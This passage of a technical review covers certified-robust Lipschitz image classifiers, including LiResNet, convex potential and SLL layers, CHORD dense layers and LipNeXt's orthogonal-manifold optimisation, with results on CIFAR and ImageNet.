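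The linear block also adds no functions that a plain convolution lacks, because it is a convolution. Any advantage over a plain network of the same depth has to come from training. Hu and colleagues tested this with three networks that were 256 channels wide and differed only in their blocks. The ordinary residual blocks had two convolutions with MinMax between them. All three used the same Lipschitz regularisation and the same loss (EMMA, which asks for a margin over every rival class). Certified robust accuracy at 36/255 was as follows, with a dash where training did not converge:

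| Dataset | Blocks | Plain convolution (%) | Nonlinear branch (%) | Linear branch (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 6 | 64.0 | 60.3 | 65.5 |
| CIFAR-10 | 12 | 59.2 | 60.0 | 66.3 |
| CIFAR-10 | 18 | – | 60.1 | 66.6 |
| CIFAR-100 | 6 | 36.5 | 33.5 | 37.2 |
| CIFAR-100 | 12 | 35.0 | 33.5 | 37.8 |
| CIFAR-100 | 18 | – | 33.6 | 38.0 |

The results for plain networks are strong evidence that optimisation causes part of the underfitting. A 12-layer plain network could copy the 6-layer one by setting six of its convolutions to the identity, which would leave the Lipschitz bound unchanged. But on CIFAR-10 its certified accuracy was 4.8 points lower than the 6-layer network's, and clean accuracy fell from 77.9% to 72.5%. A 12-layer network of linear blocks can represent the same functions as the 12-layer plain network, and its bound is computed the same way, but its certified accuracy was 7.1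 points higher, so neither a lack of suitable functions nor a looser formula for the bound can explain the difference. Hu and colleagues don't report training accuracy, but the plain network's failure to converge at 18 layers also points to optimisation.

They attribute the improvement to better gradient propagation. Initialization alone might explain it, since a linear residual block with small weights starts near the identity. Initializing the plain convolutions to the identity would test this.

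The networks with nonlinear branches converged at every depth, but tripling the number of blocks made no difference, even though each block had twice as many convolutions as a LiResNet block. This would be expected if every contribution from a branch greatly increases the general bound. Hu and colleagues found that these branches trained best when they started at zero, and extra branches that stay near zero have little effect.

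Hu and colleagues also tried linear branches in a transformer-like network that mixed information between image patches with fixed learned weights instead of attention. Making its feed-forward branches linear raised certified robust accuracy from 62.6% to 63.3% on CIFAR-10 and from 33.7% to 36.5% on CIFAR-100. So the benefit isn't confined to one architecture, though on CIFAR-10 it was much smaller than in the convolutional networks.

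### What LiResNet gained from depth, width and ImageNet

LiResNet stopped added depth from lowering accuracy, but extra blocks raised clean accuracy as little as they raised certified robust accuracy. Going from 6 to 36 blocks raised clean accuracy from 79.9% to 81.2% on CIFAR-10, from 53.6% to 55.0% on CIFAR-100 and from 43.1% to 44.3% on Tiny-ImageNet.

Width looked more productive than depth on all three datasets, but per weight, depth was at least as useful on CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100. With 12 blocks, going from 64 channels to 512 raised certified robust accuracy from 36.5% to 38.3% on CIFAR-100 and from 28.7% to 30.6% on Tiny-ImageNet. Starting from 12 blocks and 256 channels, doubling the width and tripling the depth each added 0.6 points on CIFAR-10 and 0.5 on CIFAR-100, but doubling the width quadruples the number of weights in the blocks, while tripling the depth only triples it. On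 Tiny-ImageNet, tripling the depth added only 0.1 points, which is too little to interpret because *Unlocking* lists the same 12-block network at 30.0% in one place and 30.3% in another.

In 2023 Hu and colleagues also used LiResNet to produce the first deterministic certificates on ImageNet, with 1,000 classes and images of 224 by 224 pixels. Their network had 12 blocks, 588 channels and 86 million parameters. The first layer cut each image into patches of 14 by 14 pixels, so the residual blocks worked on a 16-by-16 grid, as they did for CIFAR-10. Training took 400 epochs on eight A100 GPUs. Clean accuracy was 45.6%, and certified robust accuracy at 36/255 was 35.0%.

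Certifying all 50,000 validation images took less than a minute. Studies of randomized smoothing usually certify about 500 of these images, because each one needs around 100,000 passes through the network. Smoothing had reached higher certified accuracy on ImageNet at the same radius, although with a small probability of a false certificate. The radius is also tiny for images of this size, since a perturbation of length 36/255 spread evenly over all 150,528 pixel values changes each by less than a tenth of a brightness step.

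The number of classes seems to explain part of the low accuracy. Hu and colleagues trained LiResNets on subsets of ImageNet with 100 to 1,000 classes, using a radius of 1. As the number of classes rose from 100 to 1,000, an ordinary network lost about 10% in clean accuracy, while the LiResNet lost about 30% in both clean and certified accuracy.

### A nonlinear branch that cannot expand distances

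A residual layer can keep its nonlinear branch if the branch always pulls inputs together. This is the idea behind the convex potential layer (CPL), which Meunier, Delattre and colleagues (2021) introduced in *A Dynamical System Perspective for Lipschitz Neural Networks*. It computes

x − h·Wᵀσ(Wx + b), with h = 2/‖W‖²,

where σ is ReLU and the same matrix W appears on both sides of it. To see why this value of h keeps the layer 1-Lipschitz, take two inputs whose difference is δ, and let s be the difference between their values of σ(Wx + b).

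1. ReLU never decreases and its slope is at most 1. Each entry of s is therefore the matching entry of Wδ multiplied by a number between 0 and 1, so the inner product of s and Wδ is at least ‖s‖².
2. The outputs differ by δ − hWᵀs. The squared length of this vector is ‖δ‖² − 2h⟨s, Wδ⟩ + h²‖Wᵀs‖².
3. By step 1, the middle term is at most −2h‖s‖². The last term is at most h²‖W‖²‖s‖². The squared length is therefore at most ‖δ‖² − h(2 − h‖W‖²)‖s‖².

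The subtracted term in the last expression can't be negative as long as h is between 0 and 2/‖W‖², so the outputs are never further apart than the inputs. This proof uses the sign of the branch, which the general bound 1 + k does not account for.

With a single input, W = 1, b = 0 and h = 2, the layer computes x − 2·ReLU(x) = −|x|, which has slope 1 or −1 everywhere except at zero. Plain ReLU networks can't represent this function when their layer norms multiply to at most 1. Raising h to 3 would make the slope −2 for positive x, which breaks the Lipschitz bound of 1. If h were 1, the layer would output zero for every positive x, and later layers couldn't tell those inputs apart.

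The layer gets its name from a convex function, shaped like a bowl without separate valleys, whose gradient is the vector Wᵀσ(Wx + b). The layer moves its input one step downhill on this function. When the steps are short, two inputs never move farther apart. The limit on h prevents steps long enough to overshoot the bottom and separate them.

Meunier and colleagues start from the continuous motion of a point under a downhill force, which brings points together, and a rotation, which keeps their distances the same. A simple step x + Ax with a skew-symmetric matrix A lengthens x, because Ax is perpendicular to x. A more accurate step gives the Cayley transform, and following the rotation exactly gives the matrix exponential used in SOC. CPL and two of the main orthogonal layers therefore come from the same equation. Meunier and colleagues also tried a version of the downhill step with no limit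 on its length, but training took too long and early results weren't competitive.

CPL can still lose signal. Where all units are active, it multiplies a direction with singular value s by 1 − 2s²/‖W‖². This factor is −1 for the largest singular value, which preserves length, but only 0.02 for a singular value 0.7 times as large. The layer loses no signal if the rows of W are perpendicular and equally long, because it then flips the sign of the input's components along the active rows and leaves the rest unchanged.

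Another weakness is that the layer depends on ‖W‖, which power iteration underestimates if it stops too early. An estimate that is 1% too low makes h 2% too large, and the layer can then lengthen a vector by 4%. Twelve such layers could exceed the bound by about 60% in the worst case. Brau and colleagues mention Gram iteration as a remedy, which bounds the norm from above.

### A separate step for each unit

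CPL uses the same h for every unit, so the largest singular value of W limits them all. The SLL layer, which Araujo and colleagues introduced in 2023, generalises it by giving each unit its own step. In Brau and colleagues' summary, rewritten with one row of W per unit, it computes

x − 2WᵀD⁻¹σ(Wx + b),

where D is a diagonal matrix with positive entries. Repeating the proof for CPL with t = D⁻¹s shows that the squared distance between two outputs is at most ‖δ‖² − 4·tᵀ(D − WWᵀ)t. The layer is therefore 1-Lipschitz whenever D − WWᵀ has no negative eigenvalues. Semidefinite programming is the branch of optimisation that deals with conditions of this kind, and it gives the layer its name (the letters stand for "SDP-based Lipschitz layer").

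Setting every entry of D to ‖W‖² gives CPL. SLL instead sets entry i to the sum of the absolute values in row i of WWᵀ. This choice satisfies the condition by the same inequality that makes AOL layers 1-Lipschitz. Computing the sums takes one matrix product and no power iteration, which avoids the error from an underestimated norm.

The difference matters when the rows of W have unequal lengths. Suppose W has two perpendicular rows of lengths 1 and 0.1. When the second unit is active, CPL multiplies changes in the input along the second row by 0.98, so the unit has little effect. SLL multiplies them by −1, as it does along the first row when the first unit is active, so both units contribute fully. When many rows overlap slightly, the absolute values can add up to far more than ‖W‖², and SLL then takes shorter steps than CPL.

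Wang and Manchester's sandwich layer (2023) has no shortcut, but it also bounds the weights and the activation together. Brau and colleagues give its form as Aᵀσ(Bx + b), where an extended Cayley transform produces A and B such that AAᵀ + BBᵀ = I. Let s again be the change after the activation, and let q = ‖Bᵀs‖. Then ‖Aᵀs‖² = ‖s‖² − q², and ‖s‖² ≤ ⟨s, Bδ⟩ ≤ q‖δ‖. So ‖Aᵀs‖² is at most q(‖δ‖ − q), which never exceeds ‖δ‖²/4. Doubling the output therefore keeps the layer 1-Lipschitz.

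With this factor of 2, the layer can represent |x| as ReLU(x) + ReLU(−x) by setting the entries of B to 1/√2 and −1/√2 and both entries of A to 1/√2. The usual product of layer norms gives a bound of 2 for this construction, but the joint condition gives the correct value of 1. Unlike CPL and SLL, the sandwich layer can also have different numbers of inputs and outputs. Prach and colleagues' comparison of seven layers doesn't include it, and neither does Lai and colleagues' comparison, so its effect on certified accuracy at equal compute is unclear.

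### How large the networks had to be

Hu and colleagues collected the results for CPL and SLL alongside those for SOC, an orthogonal layer, and LiResNet. On CIFAR-10, without generated data, they were as follows:

| Network | Parameters (millions) | Clean accuracy (%) | Certified robust accuracy, 36/255 (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| SOC | 27 | 76.4 | 63.0 |
| CPL | 236 | 78.5 | 64.4 |
| SLL | 236 | 73.3 | 65.8 |
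| LiResNet, small | 5 | 78.7 | 64.4 |
| LiResNet, large | 49 | 81.3 | 66.9 |

CPL certified 1.4 points more than SOC but had almost nine times as many parameters. The SOC network used the Householder activation, and if that activation is √2-Lipschitz, as *Orthogonium* reports, the network's true certified accuracy is lower. SLL certified more images than CPL although its clean accuracy was 5.2 points lower, so it must have produced larger margins on the images it classified correctly. On Tiny-ImageNet, the 236-million-parameter SLL network certified 23.2%, compared with 29.0% for the small LiResNet.

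These networks differed in loss, training and overall design, so the table doesn't isolate the effect of the residual layer. To separate that effect from network size, Hu and colleagues replaced the linear blocks of their large LiResNet with SLL layers. Certified robust accuracy fell to 59.5% on CIFAR-10 and from 38.3% to 30.2% on CIFAR-100. They concluded that the original SLL network's accuracy came mainly from its many wide dense layers.

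That conclusion may depend on the training set-up. In Lai and colleagues' version of LiResNet, which used a different loss and generated data, the gap between SLL and the linear blocks on CIFAR-10 shrank from 7.4 points to 1.3. The larger gap is therefore more likely to reflect how well SLL trains under a particular recipe than a fixed limit on what it can represent. Prach and colleagues also found no general advantage for nonlinear residual layers in their comparison at equal training time.

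### Which functions these networks can approximate

Murari, Furuya and Schönlieb prove in *Approximation theory for 1-Lipschitz ResNets* that 1-Lipschitz residual networks with ReLU can approximate any 1-Lipschitz function with a single output arbitrarily closely on a closed and bounded set of inputs. The networks in the theorem start with a linear layer plus a bias, continue with any number of CPL-type layers of any width, and end with a weighted sum whose weight vector has Euclidean length 1.

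One of the two proofs constructs the network explicitly. Piecewise linear functions with finitely many pieces can approximate any 1-Lipschitz function while remaining 1-Lipschitz themselves. Each of these approximations is a maximum of minimums of linear functions with slope at most 1. The layer Q computes all of these linear functions at once, and the residual layers compare them in pairs. With b = 0 and a single row W = (−1/√2, 1/√2), a CPL layer turns (x₁, x₂) into (max(x₁, x₂), min(x₁, x₂)), so MinMax is a special case of CPL. Repeating this comparison produces the approximation's value.

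The theorem doesn't limit the norm of Q, so the product of the layer bounds may be much larger than 1 even though the complete network is 1-Lipschitz. If Q computes 100 linear functions with slope 1 in nearly the same direction, its norm is close to 10, and a certificate based on the product would be about ten times too small. Practical networks avoid this by limiting the norm of Q to 1, but Murari and colleagues acknowledge that their theorem doesn't cover networks with that limit. Brau and colleagues cite the theorem as evidence that residual layers such as CPL and SLL are sufficiently expressive, but the proof doesn't show this for certified networks as people build them.

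A second theorem gives a bound that one can check layer by layer. It uses a network three units wider than the input, or 3,075 units for CIFAR-10. The network carries a copy of the image through every layer, computes one linear function at a time and keeps a running maximum and minimum. Extra linear layers between the residual ones select the next function. These layers can increase Euclidean length, so the proof treats the copy of the image as one block and each of the other three units as its own block. It tracks only the largest change in any block, and no layer can make that exceed the change in the input, so the whole network is 1-Lipschitz.

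*Dynamical systems' based neural networks* (2022) also allows layers that expand distances, provided that other layers contract them enough to compensate. If a continuous motion expands distances at a rate of at most L for a time t₁ and then contracts them at a rate of at least μ for a time t₂, the overall map is 1-Lipschitz whenever Lt₁ ≤ μt₂. For example, an expansion at rate 1 for 0.1 units of time needs a contraction at rate 0.5 for at least 0.2 units. A network approximates these motions with discrete steps, which must also preserve the bound.

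Murari and colleagues prove their two main theorems for a single output, while a classifier needs one score per class. They extend the first theorem to several outputs, but the approximating networks are then not guaranteed to be 1-Lipschitz. Brau and colleagues describe the general case as unknown.

The theorems also give no useful limit on how large the network must be. In the fixed-width construction, depth grows with the number of linear pieces, which can grow exponentially with the input dimension for an arbitrary 1-Lipschitz function. A good image classifier may need far fewer pieces, but neither theorem gives an estimate. They also don't show that training would find the right weights. Hu and colleagues' 12-layer plain network could represent everything their 6-layer one could, but it certified fewer images.

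## Adding large dense layers at the end of the network

LiResNet made deeper certified networks trainable, but its extra blocks added little accuracy. In *A Recipe*, Hu and colleagues attributed this to loose layer bounds and argued for adding capacity with a different kind of layer. Starting from the LiResNet with 12 blocks and 512 channels, they tried adding large dense layers near the output and layers that mix distant parts of the image, but only the dense layers made much difference.

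### Mixing distant parts of the image

A 3-by-3 convolution combines each position only with its neighbours. Attention can combine distant positions, but standard attention has no global Lipschitz constant. Hu and colleagues used a spatial-MLP block instead, whose mixing weights don't depend on the image. For CIFAR-10, each LiResNet channel is a 16-by-16 grid, or 256 numbers. The block takes these numbers as a vector x and computes x + Wx, where W is a 256-by-256 matrix that all channels share, so each output position can depend on every input position. The block is linear, so its Lipschitz constant is ‖I + W‖.

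Placing eight of these blocks after the last convolution raised certified robust accuracy at 36/255 by 0.2 points on CIFAR-10 and lowered it by 0.3 points on CIFAR-100. Placing one after every convolution raised it by 0.3 points on CIFAR-10 and 0.2 on CIFAR-100. With 10,000 test images, changes this small could easily be due to chance.

One possible reason is that each W has only 65,536 weights. Hu and colleagues therefore split the channels into as many as 32 groups and gave each group its own matrix, so the Lipschitz constant is the largest ‖I + Wᵢ‖ among the groups. With 32 groups, a block has 2.1 million weights, almost as many as a 3-by-3 convolution with 512 channels. But changing the number of groups made little difference. LiResNet therefore needed something other than more parameters or access to distant positions.

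### Eight dense layers

A dense layer connects every input number to every output number. In LiResNet, one or two layers called the neck turn the feature maps into a single vector, which goes to the classification head. Hu and colleagues inserted eight dense layers of 2,048 units between the neck and the head. Older classifiers such as VGG also ended in large dense layers, as did the SLL network. In *Almost-Orthogonal Layers for Efficient General-Purpose Lipschitz Networks* (2022), Prach and Lampert trained a network of nine dense AOL layers without convolutions and reached certified robust accuracy comparable to that of earlier specialised methods.

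Dense layers add many weights with little computation. A 2,048-by-2,048 matrix has 4.2 million weights and uses each once per image. A 3-by-3 convolution with 512 channels has 2.4 million weights but applies them at all 256 positions, which takes 604 million multiplications. Adding eight dense layers to LiResNet increases it from 49 million to about 83 million parameters, but takes less than 6% as many multiplications as adding one more convolutional block.

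Hu and colleagues measured the effect of each change on certified robust accuracy at 36/255:

| Network | CIFAR-10 (%) | CIFAR-100 (%) |
|---|---|---|
| LiResNet, 12 blocks, 512 channels | 70.0 | 41.5 |
| With 8 dense layers | 73.4 | 43.6 |
| With 16 dense layers | 73.7 | 44.0 |
| With 8 dense layers and an orthogonalised neck | 74.5 | 44.9 |
| With 8 CHORD layers and an orthogonalised neck | 75.6 | 46.5 |

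All five networks were trained on both real and generated images. A better set of generated images later raised the figures in the last row to 78.1% and 50.1%.

The first eight dense layers added 3.4 points on CIFAR-10 and 2.1 on CIFAR-100, but the next eight added only 0.3 and 0.4. The dense layers in the second and third rows used Lipschitz regularisation, so they were not constrained to be orthogonal. Accuracy still rose even though they added eight more factors to the product bound, so looseness that compounds with every layer is probably not the only reason convolutional blocks had stopped helping.

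The table doesn't include a network with the same number of extra weights in convolutional blocks, which would take about 14 more blocks. In the earlier depth experiment, which used 256 channels and no generated data, doubling the number of blocks from 12 to 24 added no more than half a point on either dataset. The missing network would probably have gained much less than 3.4 points while requiring far more computation.

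Orthogonalising the neck and switching to CHORD layers added 2.2 points on CIFAR-10 and 2.9 on CIFAR-100. On CIFAR-100, changing how training controlled the dense layers helped more than adding them had.

The training radius may also have changed between rows. The first row matches the published result for the original LiResNet, which was trained at radii up to 72/255, and *A Recipe* raised the maximum to 108/255. Training for larger margins tends to lower accuracy at small radii, so the table may slightly understate the benefit of the dense layers.

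### The CHORD layer

CHORD stands for Cholesky-orthogonalised residual dense. The layer stores an unconstrained n-by-n matrix V and computes an orthogonal matrix W from it as follows:

1. Form M = I + V.
2. Compute the Gram matrix G = MMᵀ, which contains the inner products between the rows of M.
3. Find the Cholesky factor of G. This is the lower triangular matrix L (zeros above the diagonal) that has positive diagonal entries and satisfies LLᵀ = G. It exists and is unique if M is invertible.
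4. Solve LW = M for W, one row at a time from the top.

The result is orthogonal because WWᵀ = L⁻¹MMᵀ(L⁻¹)ᵀ = L⁻¹LLᵀ(L⁻¹)ᵀ = I.

For example, let V have rows (0.5, 2) and (−0.5, 0), so that M has rows (1.5, 2) and (−0.5, 1). The squared lengths of these rows are 6.25 and 1.25, and their inner product is 1.25. G therefore has rows (6.25, 1.25) and (1.25, 1.25). The first diagonal entry of L is √6.25 = 2.5, the entry below it is 1.25/2.5 = 0.5, and the last is √(1.25 − 0.5²) = 1. Solving LW = M then gives

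first row of W = (1.5, 2)/2.5 = (0.6, 0.8),

second row of W = (−0.5, 1) − 0.5·(0.6, 0.8) = (−0.8, 0.6).

This is the 53-degree rotation from the earlier examples of orthogonal maps.

The Gram–Schmidt process, the textbook way to make vectors perpendicular, gives the same matrix. It rescales the first row to length 1, subtracts from the second row its component along the first, and rescales what remains. The result depends on row order, since the first row keeps its direction and only later rows can change theirs. LOT instead computes the polar factor, which adjusts all rows together and for this M would be a 45-degree rotation.

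Hu and colleagues describe the Cholesky method as faster and more numerically stable than running Gram–Schmidt directly, and typically twice as fast as the Cayley transform. But its stability depends on M, because forming the Gram matrix G squares the ratio of the largest singular value to the smallest. A ratio of 1,000 for M becomes a million for G, which is close to the limit of 32-bit arithmetic. The method is one of five options for dense layers in *Orthogonium*, a library by Boissin and colleagues.

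The word "residual" refers only to the first step, which adds I to V. The finished layer is a single orthogonal matrix, without a separate shortcut. Adding I changes where training starts but not which matrices the layer can produce, because any invertible M equals I + V for some V. With V near zero, W is near the identity, so eight new layers initially do little more than apply their activations to the output of the neck. The singular values of M also start close to 1, which keeps the Cholesky step accurate.

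Adding the identity also changes the effect of weight decay, which pulls parameters towards zero during training. Weight decay shrinks V, which moves W towards the identity. If I were not added, weight decay would shrink M itself, which would not affect W because multiplying M by a positive number leaves W unchanged. Lai and colleagues add a scaled version of the identity in their dense layers and call it a training trick.

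Like other orthogonal layers, a CHORD layer has only about half as many degrees of freedom as stored numbers. For example, if V is zero above its diagonal and M has a positive diagonal, W is the identity whatever the other entries are.

### Comparing kinds of dense layer

To find out how much the type of dense layer matters, Hu and colleagues kept the regularised convolutions, the training settings and the final mix of real and generated images, and changed only how the dense layers obeyed the Lipschitz bound:

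| Dense layer | CIFAR-10 clean (%) | CIFAR-10, 36/255 (%) | CIFAR-10, 108/255 (%) | CIFAR-100, 36/255 (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AOL | 85.1 | 75.4 | 50.0 | – |
| SLL | 85.5 | 75.6 | 52.3 | 48.9 |
| Sandwich | 85.4 | 76.1 | 51.0 | 48.3 |
| Lipschitz-regularised | 86.1 | 77.0 | 52.4 | 48.2 |
| Cayley | 86.3 | 77.2 | 52.1 | 49.1 |
| Matrix exponential | 87.0 | 78.1 | 53.6 | 49.8 |
| CHORD | 87.0 | 78.1 | 53.5 | 50.1 |

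The three exactly orthogonal layers had the highest certified robust accuracy at 36/255 on both datasets. But orthogonality doesn't explain why the Cayley layer's certified accuracy was 0.9 points lower than that of the other two on CIFAR-10. The Cayley transform, the exponential and the Cholesky method can all produce almost any rotation, so the gap must come from training or from chance. Each figure has a sampling error of about 0.4 points, and the comparison doesn't include the spread between repeated runs.

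Neither method is better in general, since Cayley came out ahead of Cholesky when Lai and colleagues used both for LiResNet's convolutions.

AOL and SLL certified the fewest images on CIFAR-10. *LipNeXt* reports experiments in which both kinds of layer become nearly orthogonal by the end of Lipschitz training. If that also happened here, their lower accuracy may come from a slower or less direct path through training rather than a lack of suitable matrices at the end. The SLL result uses corrected code, because Hu and colleagues found that the public implementation was not 1-Lipschitz and worked out a fix with its developers. Certificates from the uncorrected version may be invalid.

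CHORD and the matrix exponential reached nearly the same accuracy, but CHORD was faster. One epoch on CIFAR-10 took 32.4 seconds with CHORD, 37.8 with Cayley and 51.2 with the exponential on the same A100 machine. Training for 800 epochs would therefore take 7.2, 8.4 and 11.4 hours. The convolutions kept Lipschitz regularisation, also for speed, because orthogonalising them would have required Fourier transforms of the feature maps.

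### Why regularised dense layers start slowly

Early in training, the network with regularised dense layers certified fewer test images than the networks with SLL or sandwich layers, but it overtook them after roughly 300 to 600 epochs. Hu and colleagues explain that a regularised layer has to learn to be nearly orthogonal, while an orthogonal layer is orthogonal from the first step. They also cite Leino's finding that power iteration needs more rounds to give a reliable gradient for this purpose when the vectors are longer.

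Regularising the spectral norm is a slow way to bring a layer's singular values close together. If u and v are the singular vectors for the largest singular value of the weight matrix W, the gradient of ‖W‖ with respect to W is uvᵀ, so a small step against it lowers that value and leaves the others unchanged. A layer of 2,048 units has 2,048 singular values, so evening them out takes many steps. Regularisation also doesn't raise the small ones directly. They rise only through the pressure to increase the margins.

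Hu and colleagues argue that convolutions are less affected because the size of their singular vectors depends only on the kernel. This part of their argument is less convincing, because power iteration on a convolution works with a whole feature map. For 512 channels on a 16-by-16 grid, that map has 131,072 numbers, many more than 2,048. Weight sharing is a more plausible reason. Each kernel weight acts at every position, so one step changes many singular values together.

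The slow start suggests that optimisation accounts for part of the 1.1-point gap between regularised and CHORD layers on CIFAR-10, and longer training might narrow it. But CHORD layers also start near the identity, which could help even without orthogonality. Hu and colleagues define a regularised dense layer of the form (I + W)x, which would separate the two effects, but they give no separate result for it.

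### Do dense layers add capacity without overfitting?

In ordinary networks, large dense layers overfit easily. Hu and colleagues argue that the Lipschitz bound keeps the function smooth, so dense layers can add capacity "without significantly overfitting". Their evidence is that certified accuracy on test images rose, so any overfitting was not severe enough to cancel the benefit. But they don't report certified accuracy on the training images, so the gap between training and test accuracy could still have grown.

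Results without generated data offer an indirect test, because a network that overfits should gain less from extra layers when it has fewer images. The table gives certified robust accuracy at 36/255 for networks trained on real images only. The last column comes from the reruns that Lai and colleagues made for comparison with their own network:

| Dataset | Original LiResNet (%) | With dense layers, Hu and colleagues (%) | With dense layers, Lai and colleagues (%) |
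|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 66.9 | 69.2 | 69.8 |
| CIFAR-100 | 38.3 | 39.0 | 40.2 |
| Tiny-ImageNet | 30.6 | – | 26.2 |
| ImageNet | 35.0 | – | 35.3 |

The changes to the dense layers and the neck added 5.6 points on CIFAR-10 and 5.0 on CIFAR-100 with generated images, but only 2.3 to 2.9 and 0.7 to 1.9 without them. The larger network therefore seems to have had too little data without the generated images, which is evidence against the idea that the Lipschitz bound alone prevents overfitting. *A Recipe* also reports that the network with dense layers overfitted when it trained on generated images alone.

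The smaller gain on CIFAR-10 came from larger margins. Clean accuracy was nearly the same, at 81.0% in the rerun by Lai and colleagues and 81.3% for the original network, but more of the correct predictions had a sufficient certified radius. This fits the view that dense layers help a network satisfy a demanding objective, although the larger training radius would also have increased the margins.

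On Tiny-ImageNet, the network with added dense layers had a certified accuracy 4.4 percentage points lower than the original LiResNet. Overfitting could explain this, since the original already overfitted this dataset easily. But the training settings also differed, and these can have a large effect. For example, a new loss alone raised BRONet's certified accuracy from 26.9% to 29.0%. The result therefore suggests that dense layers may do harm on small datasets with many classes, but doesn't prove it.

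On ImageNet, the rerun certified only 0.3 points more than the original LiResNet, even though a shortage of data should matter less with over a million training images. In *A Recipe*, Hu and colleagues reported 38.3%, a gain of 3.3 points, but their network also trained on two million generated images. The rerun suggests that these images, rather than the dense layers alone, produced nearly all of that gain.

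### Later networks with and without dense layers

BRONet keeps the dense layers, and its larger CIFAR version has eight of them with 2,048 units each. Lai and colleagues include these layers to add depth and capability, and use the Cholesky method to make them orthogonal. They compare different convolutions, losses and block reflector ranks, but don't test the network without its dense layers.

High certified accuracy doesn't require a stack of dense layers after the neck. *LipNeXt* omits them and replaces the neck with a pooling step that computes the Euclidean length of each channel's values across the whole image, then passes the result straight to the classification head. One reason is that its optimiser works only with square matrices. Without generated data, a version with 64 million parameters certified 71.2% on CIFAR-10 and 41.3% on CIFAR-100 at a radius of 36/255, while BRONet reached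 70.6% and 40.2% with 68 million.

However, LipNeXt still relies on large orthogonal matrices. Each of its 32 blocks applies two 1,024-by-1,024 matrices to the channel values at every position, and these matrices hold practically all of the network's parameters. CHORD layers add the same kind of capacity, but they are applied only once per image, at the end of the network. LipNeXt also uses a different optimiser and activation, so its results can't isolate the effect of where the matrices are placed. A more direct test would be to train BRONet without its dense layers, using the freed parameters in the convolutions.

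## Widening and deepening orthogonal networks to billions of parameters

In *LipNeXt*, Kai Hu, Haoqi Hu and Matt Fredrikson trained versions of their network with 64 million to two billion parameters. Earlier orthogonal networks stayed smaller because they had to compute each orthogonal matrix from free parameters at every training step, and many also used Fourier transforms to orthogonalise their convolutions. LipNeXt instead updates the orthogonal matrices directly and replaces convolutions with shifts.

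### Stepping from one orthogonal matrix to another

The n-by-n orthogonal matrices form a curved surface, the orthogonal manifold, inside the space of all n-by-n matrices. An ordinary gradient step follows a straight line and leaves this surface. Manifold optimisation, which Brau and colleagues treat as a third way to enforce a Lipschitz bound alongside regularisation and parameterisation, follows the surface instead:

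1. Compute the ordinary gradient G of the loss with respect to the orthogonal matrix X.
2. Keep only the part of G that points along the surface. Directions along the surface at X have the form XA, where A is skew-symmetric, and the closest one to G has A = ½(XᵀG − GᵀX).
3. Replace X with X·exp(−ηA), where η is the learning rate. The exponential of a skew-symmetric matrix is orthogonal, so the new X is orthogonal too.

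For example, let X be the 2-by-2 identity and let G have rows (1, 3) and (1, 2). With η = 0.1, an ordinary step gives a matrix with rows (0.9, −0.3) and (−0.1, 0.8), which isn't orthogonal. The manifold step uses only the skew-symmetric part of G, which has rows (0, 1) and (−1, 0), and turns X by 0.1 radians, or 5.7 degrees. It discards the rest of G, which would only have stretched or sheared X.

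SOC sums several terms of the exponential series to build a whole layer. Here the exponential covers only one training step, so fewer terms are usually enough. Hu, Hu and Fredrikson choose the number of terms by the step's Frobenius norm, the square root of the sum of its squared entries. They stop at the squared term if the norm is below 0.05, at the cubed term if it is below 0.25, and at the fourth-power term if it is below 1. For larger steps they compute the full exponential. With the shortened series, an update adds at most five matrix products.

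This adds little computation to training. For a 4,096-by-4,096 matrix applied to 256 positions in each of 1,024 images, the five products take less than 3% as many multiplications as the forward and backward passes through that matrix.

It is less clear how often the short series suffices in the widest networks. LipNeXt uses a version of Adam, a common optimiser that limits each entry of the step to roughly the learning rate. At a learning rate of 0.001, a 4,096-by-4,096 step could have a norm of about 4, which would require the full exponential. Typical steps are smaller because noisy gradients partly cancel in Adam's running average, but *LipNeXt* doesn't report how often each series was used.

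Adam can rescale updates without breaking orthogonality if it keeps its running averages for the skew-symmetric matrix A. The squared entries of A form a symmetric matrix, and dividing a skew-symmetric matrix entry by entry by a symmetric one leaves it skew-symmetric. The published pseudocode averages XA instead and never converts it back, which would lose orthogonality. This is probably an error in the pseudocode, since the surrounding text describes the updates as skew-symmetric.

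### Correcting the drift

Truncating the series leaves a small error. For a rotation by θ radians, stopping at the squared term makes vectors longer by a factor of about 1 + θ⁴/8, while stopping at the cubed or fourth-power term makes them slightly shorter, so only the shortest series can push the Lipschitz constant above 1. A step with a norm below 0.05 can't turn any direction by more than 0.035 radians, so the Lipschitz constant exceeds 1 by at most two parts in ten million. If every step in a 1,000-step epoch had this maximum error in the same direction, a network with 64 such matrices would exceed its bound by about 1.3%.

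Hu, Hu and Fredrikson remove this drift once an epoch by using a singular value decomposition to replace every matrix with its polar factor, which is the closest orthogonal matrix. LOT computes the polar factor at every training step.

LipNeXt also adapts Lookahead, a technique that periodically moves the weights halfway back to where they were several steps earlier. Averaging two orthogonal matrices directly would break orthogonality. For instance, the average of the identity and a 90-degree rotation shrinks every vector to about 0.71 of its length. LipNeXt instead adds up the skew-symmetric steps, returns to the earlier matrix and applies the exponential of half the sum. This is exact when the steps are rotations in the same plane, and a good approximation when they are small.

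Other optimisers avoid the exponential. *Fast and accurate optimization on the orthogonal manifold without retraction* (Ablin and Peyré, 2022) introduced Landing, which lets a matrix leave the manifold and gradually pulls it back. *An Embarrassingly Simple Way to Optimize Orthogonal Matrices at Scale* (Javaloy and Vergari, 2026) found that with many matrices to optimise, it was uncertain when Landing would return to the manifold. The paper's own method, POGO, takes a step X − ηXA and then applies one round of Björck iteration. This correction can't leave a singular value above 1, because 1.5s − 0.5s³ has its maximum of 1 at s = 1. A POGO update also takes five matrix products, but needs no periodic decomposition.

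Javaloy and Vergari object to Adam's entry-by-entry rescaling because applying it to G gives a different direction from applying it to A. They prefer a variant that rescales whole vectors. On a CIFAR-10 network with orthogonality constraints, training took three minutes with POGO and 17 hours with another recent method. The experiment measured ordinary test accuracy but not certificates.

Later work has adapted Muon, an optimiser that measures step size by the spectral norm, to matrices with perpendicular unit rows or columns. *Muon on the Stiefel Manifold Admits an Exact Closed-Form Update* (2026) derives an exact formula for the adapted step. *Infeasible Momentum Orthogonalized Methods for Optimization on the Stiefel Manifold* (2026) compares several such optimisers on a three-layer CIFAR-10 network. Manifold Muon took three times as long per epoch as Landing, and a new method that avoids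 Manifold Muon's inner optimisation problem reached similar accuracy. The network has only about 400,000 weights, so the result may not hold for a network as large as LipNeXt.

### Mixing positions by shifting channels

A LipNeXt block works on a grid of positions, each holding a vector of C channel values. It has five steps:

1. Add a learned number to each position, the same for all of its channels, so that later layers can tell positions apart.
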